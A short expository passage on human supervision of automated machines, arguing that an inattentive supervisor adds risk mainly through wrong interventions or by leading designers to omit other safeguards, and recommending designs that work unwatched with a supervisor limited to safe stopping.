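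An inattentive supervisor makes a machine more dangerous only by intervening wrongly, as the Watchkeeper pilot did by cutting the engine, or when designers leave out other safeguards because they expect the supervisor to catch everything. A company can avoid the second problem by designing the machine as if nobody were watching. If it then limits the supervisor to stopping the machine safely, even a supervisor who catches a tenth of the remaining failures is useful.
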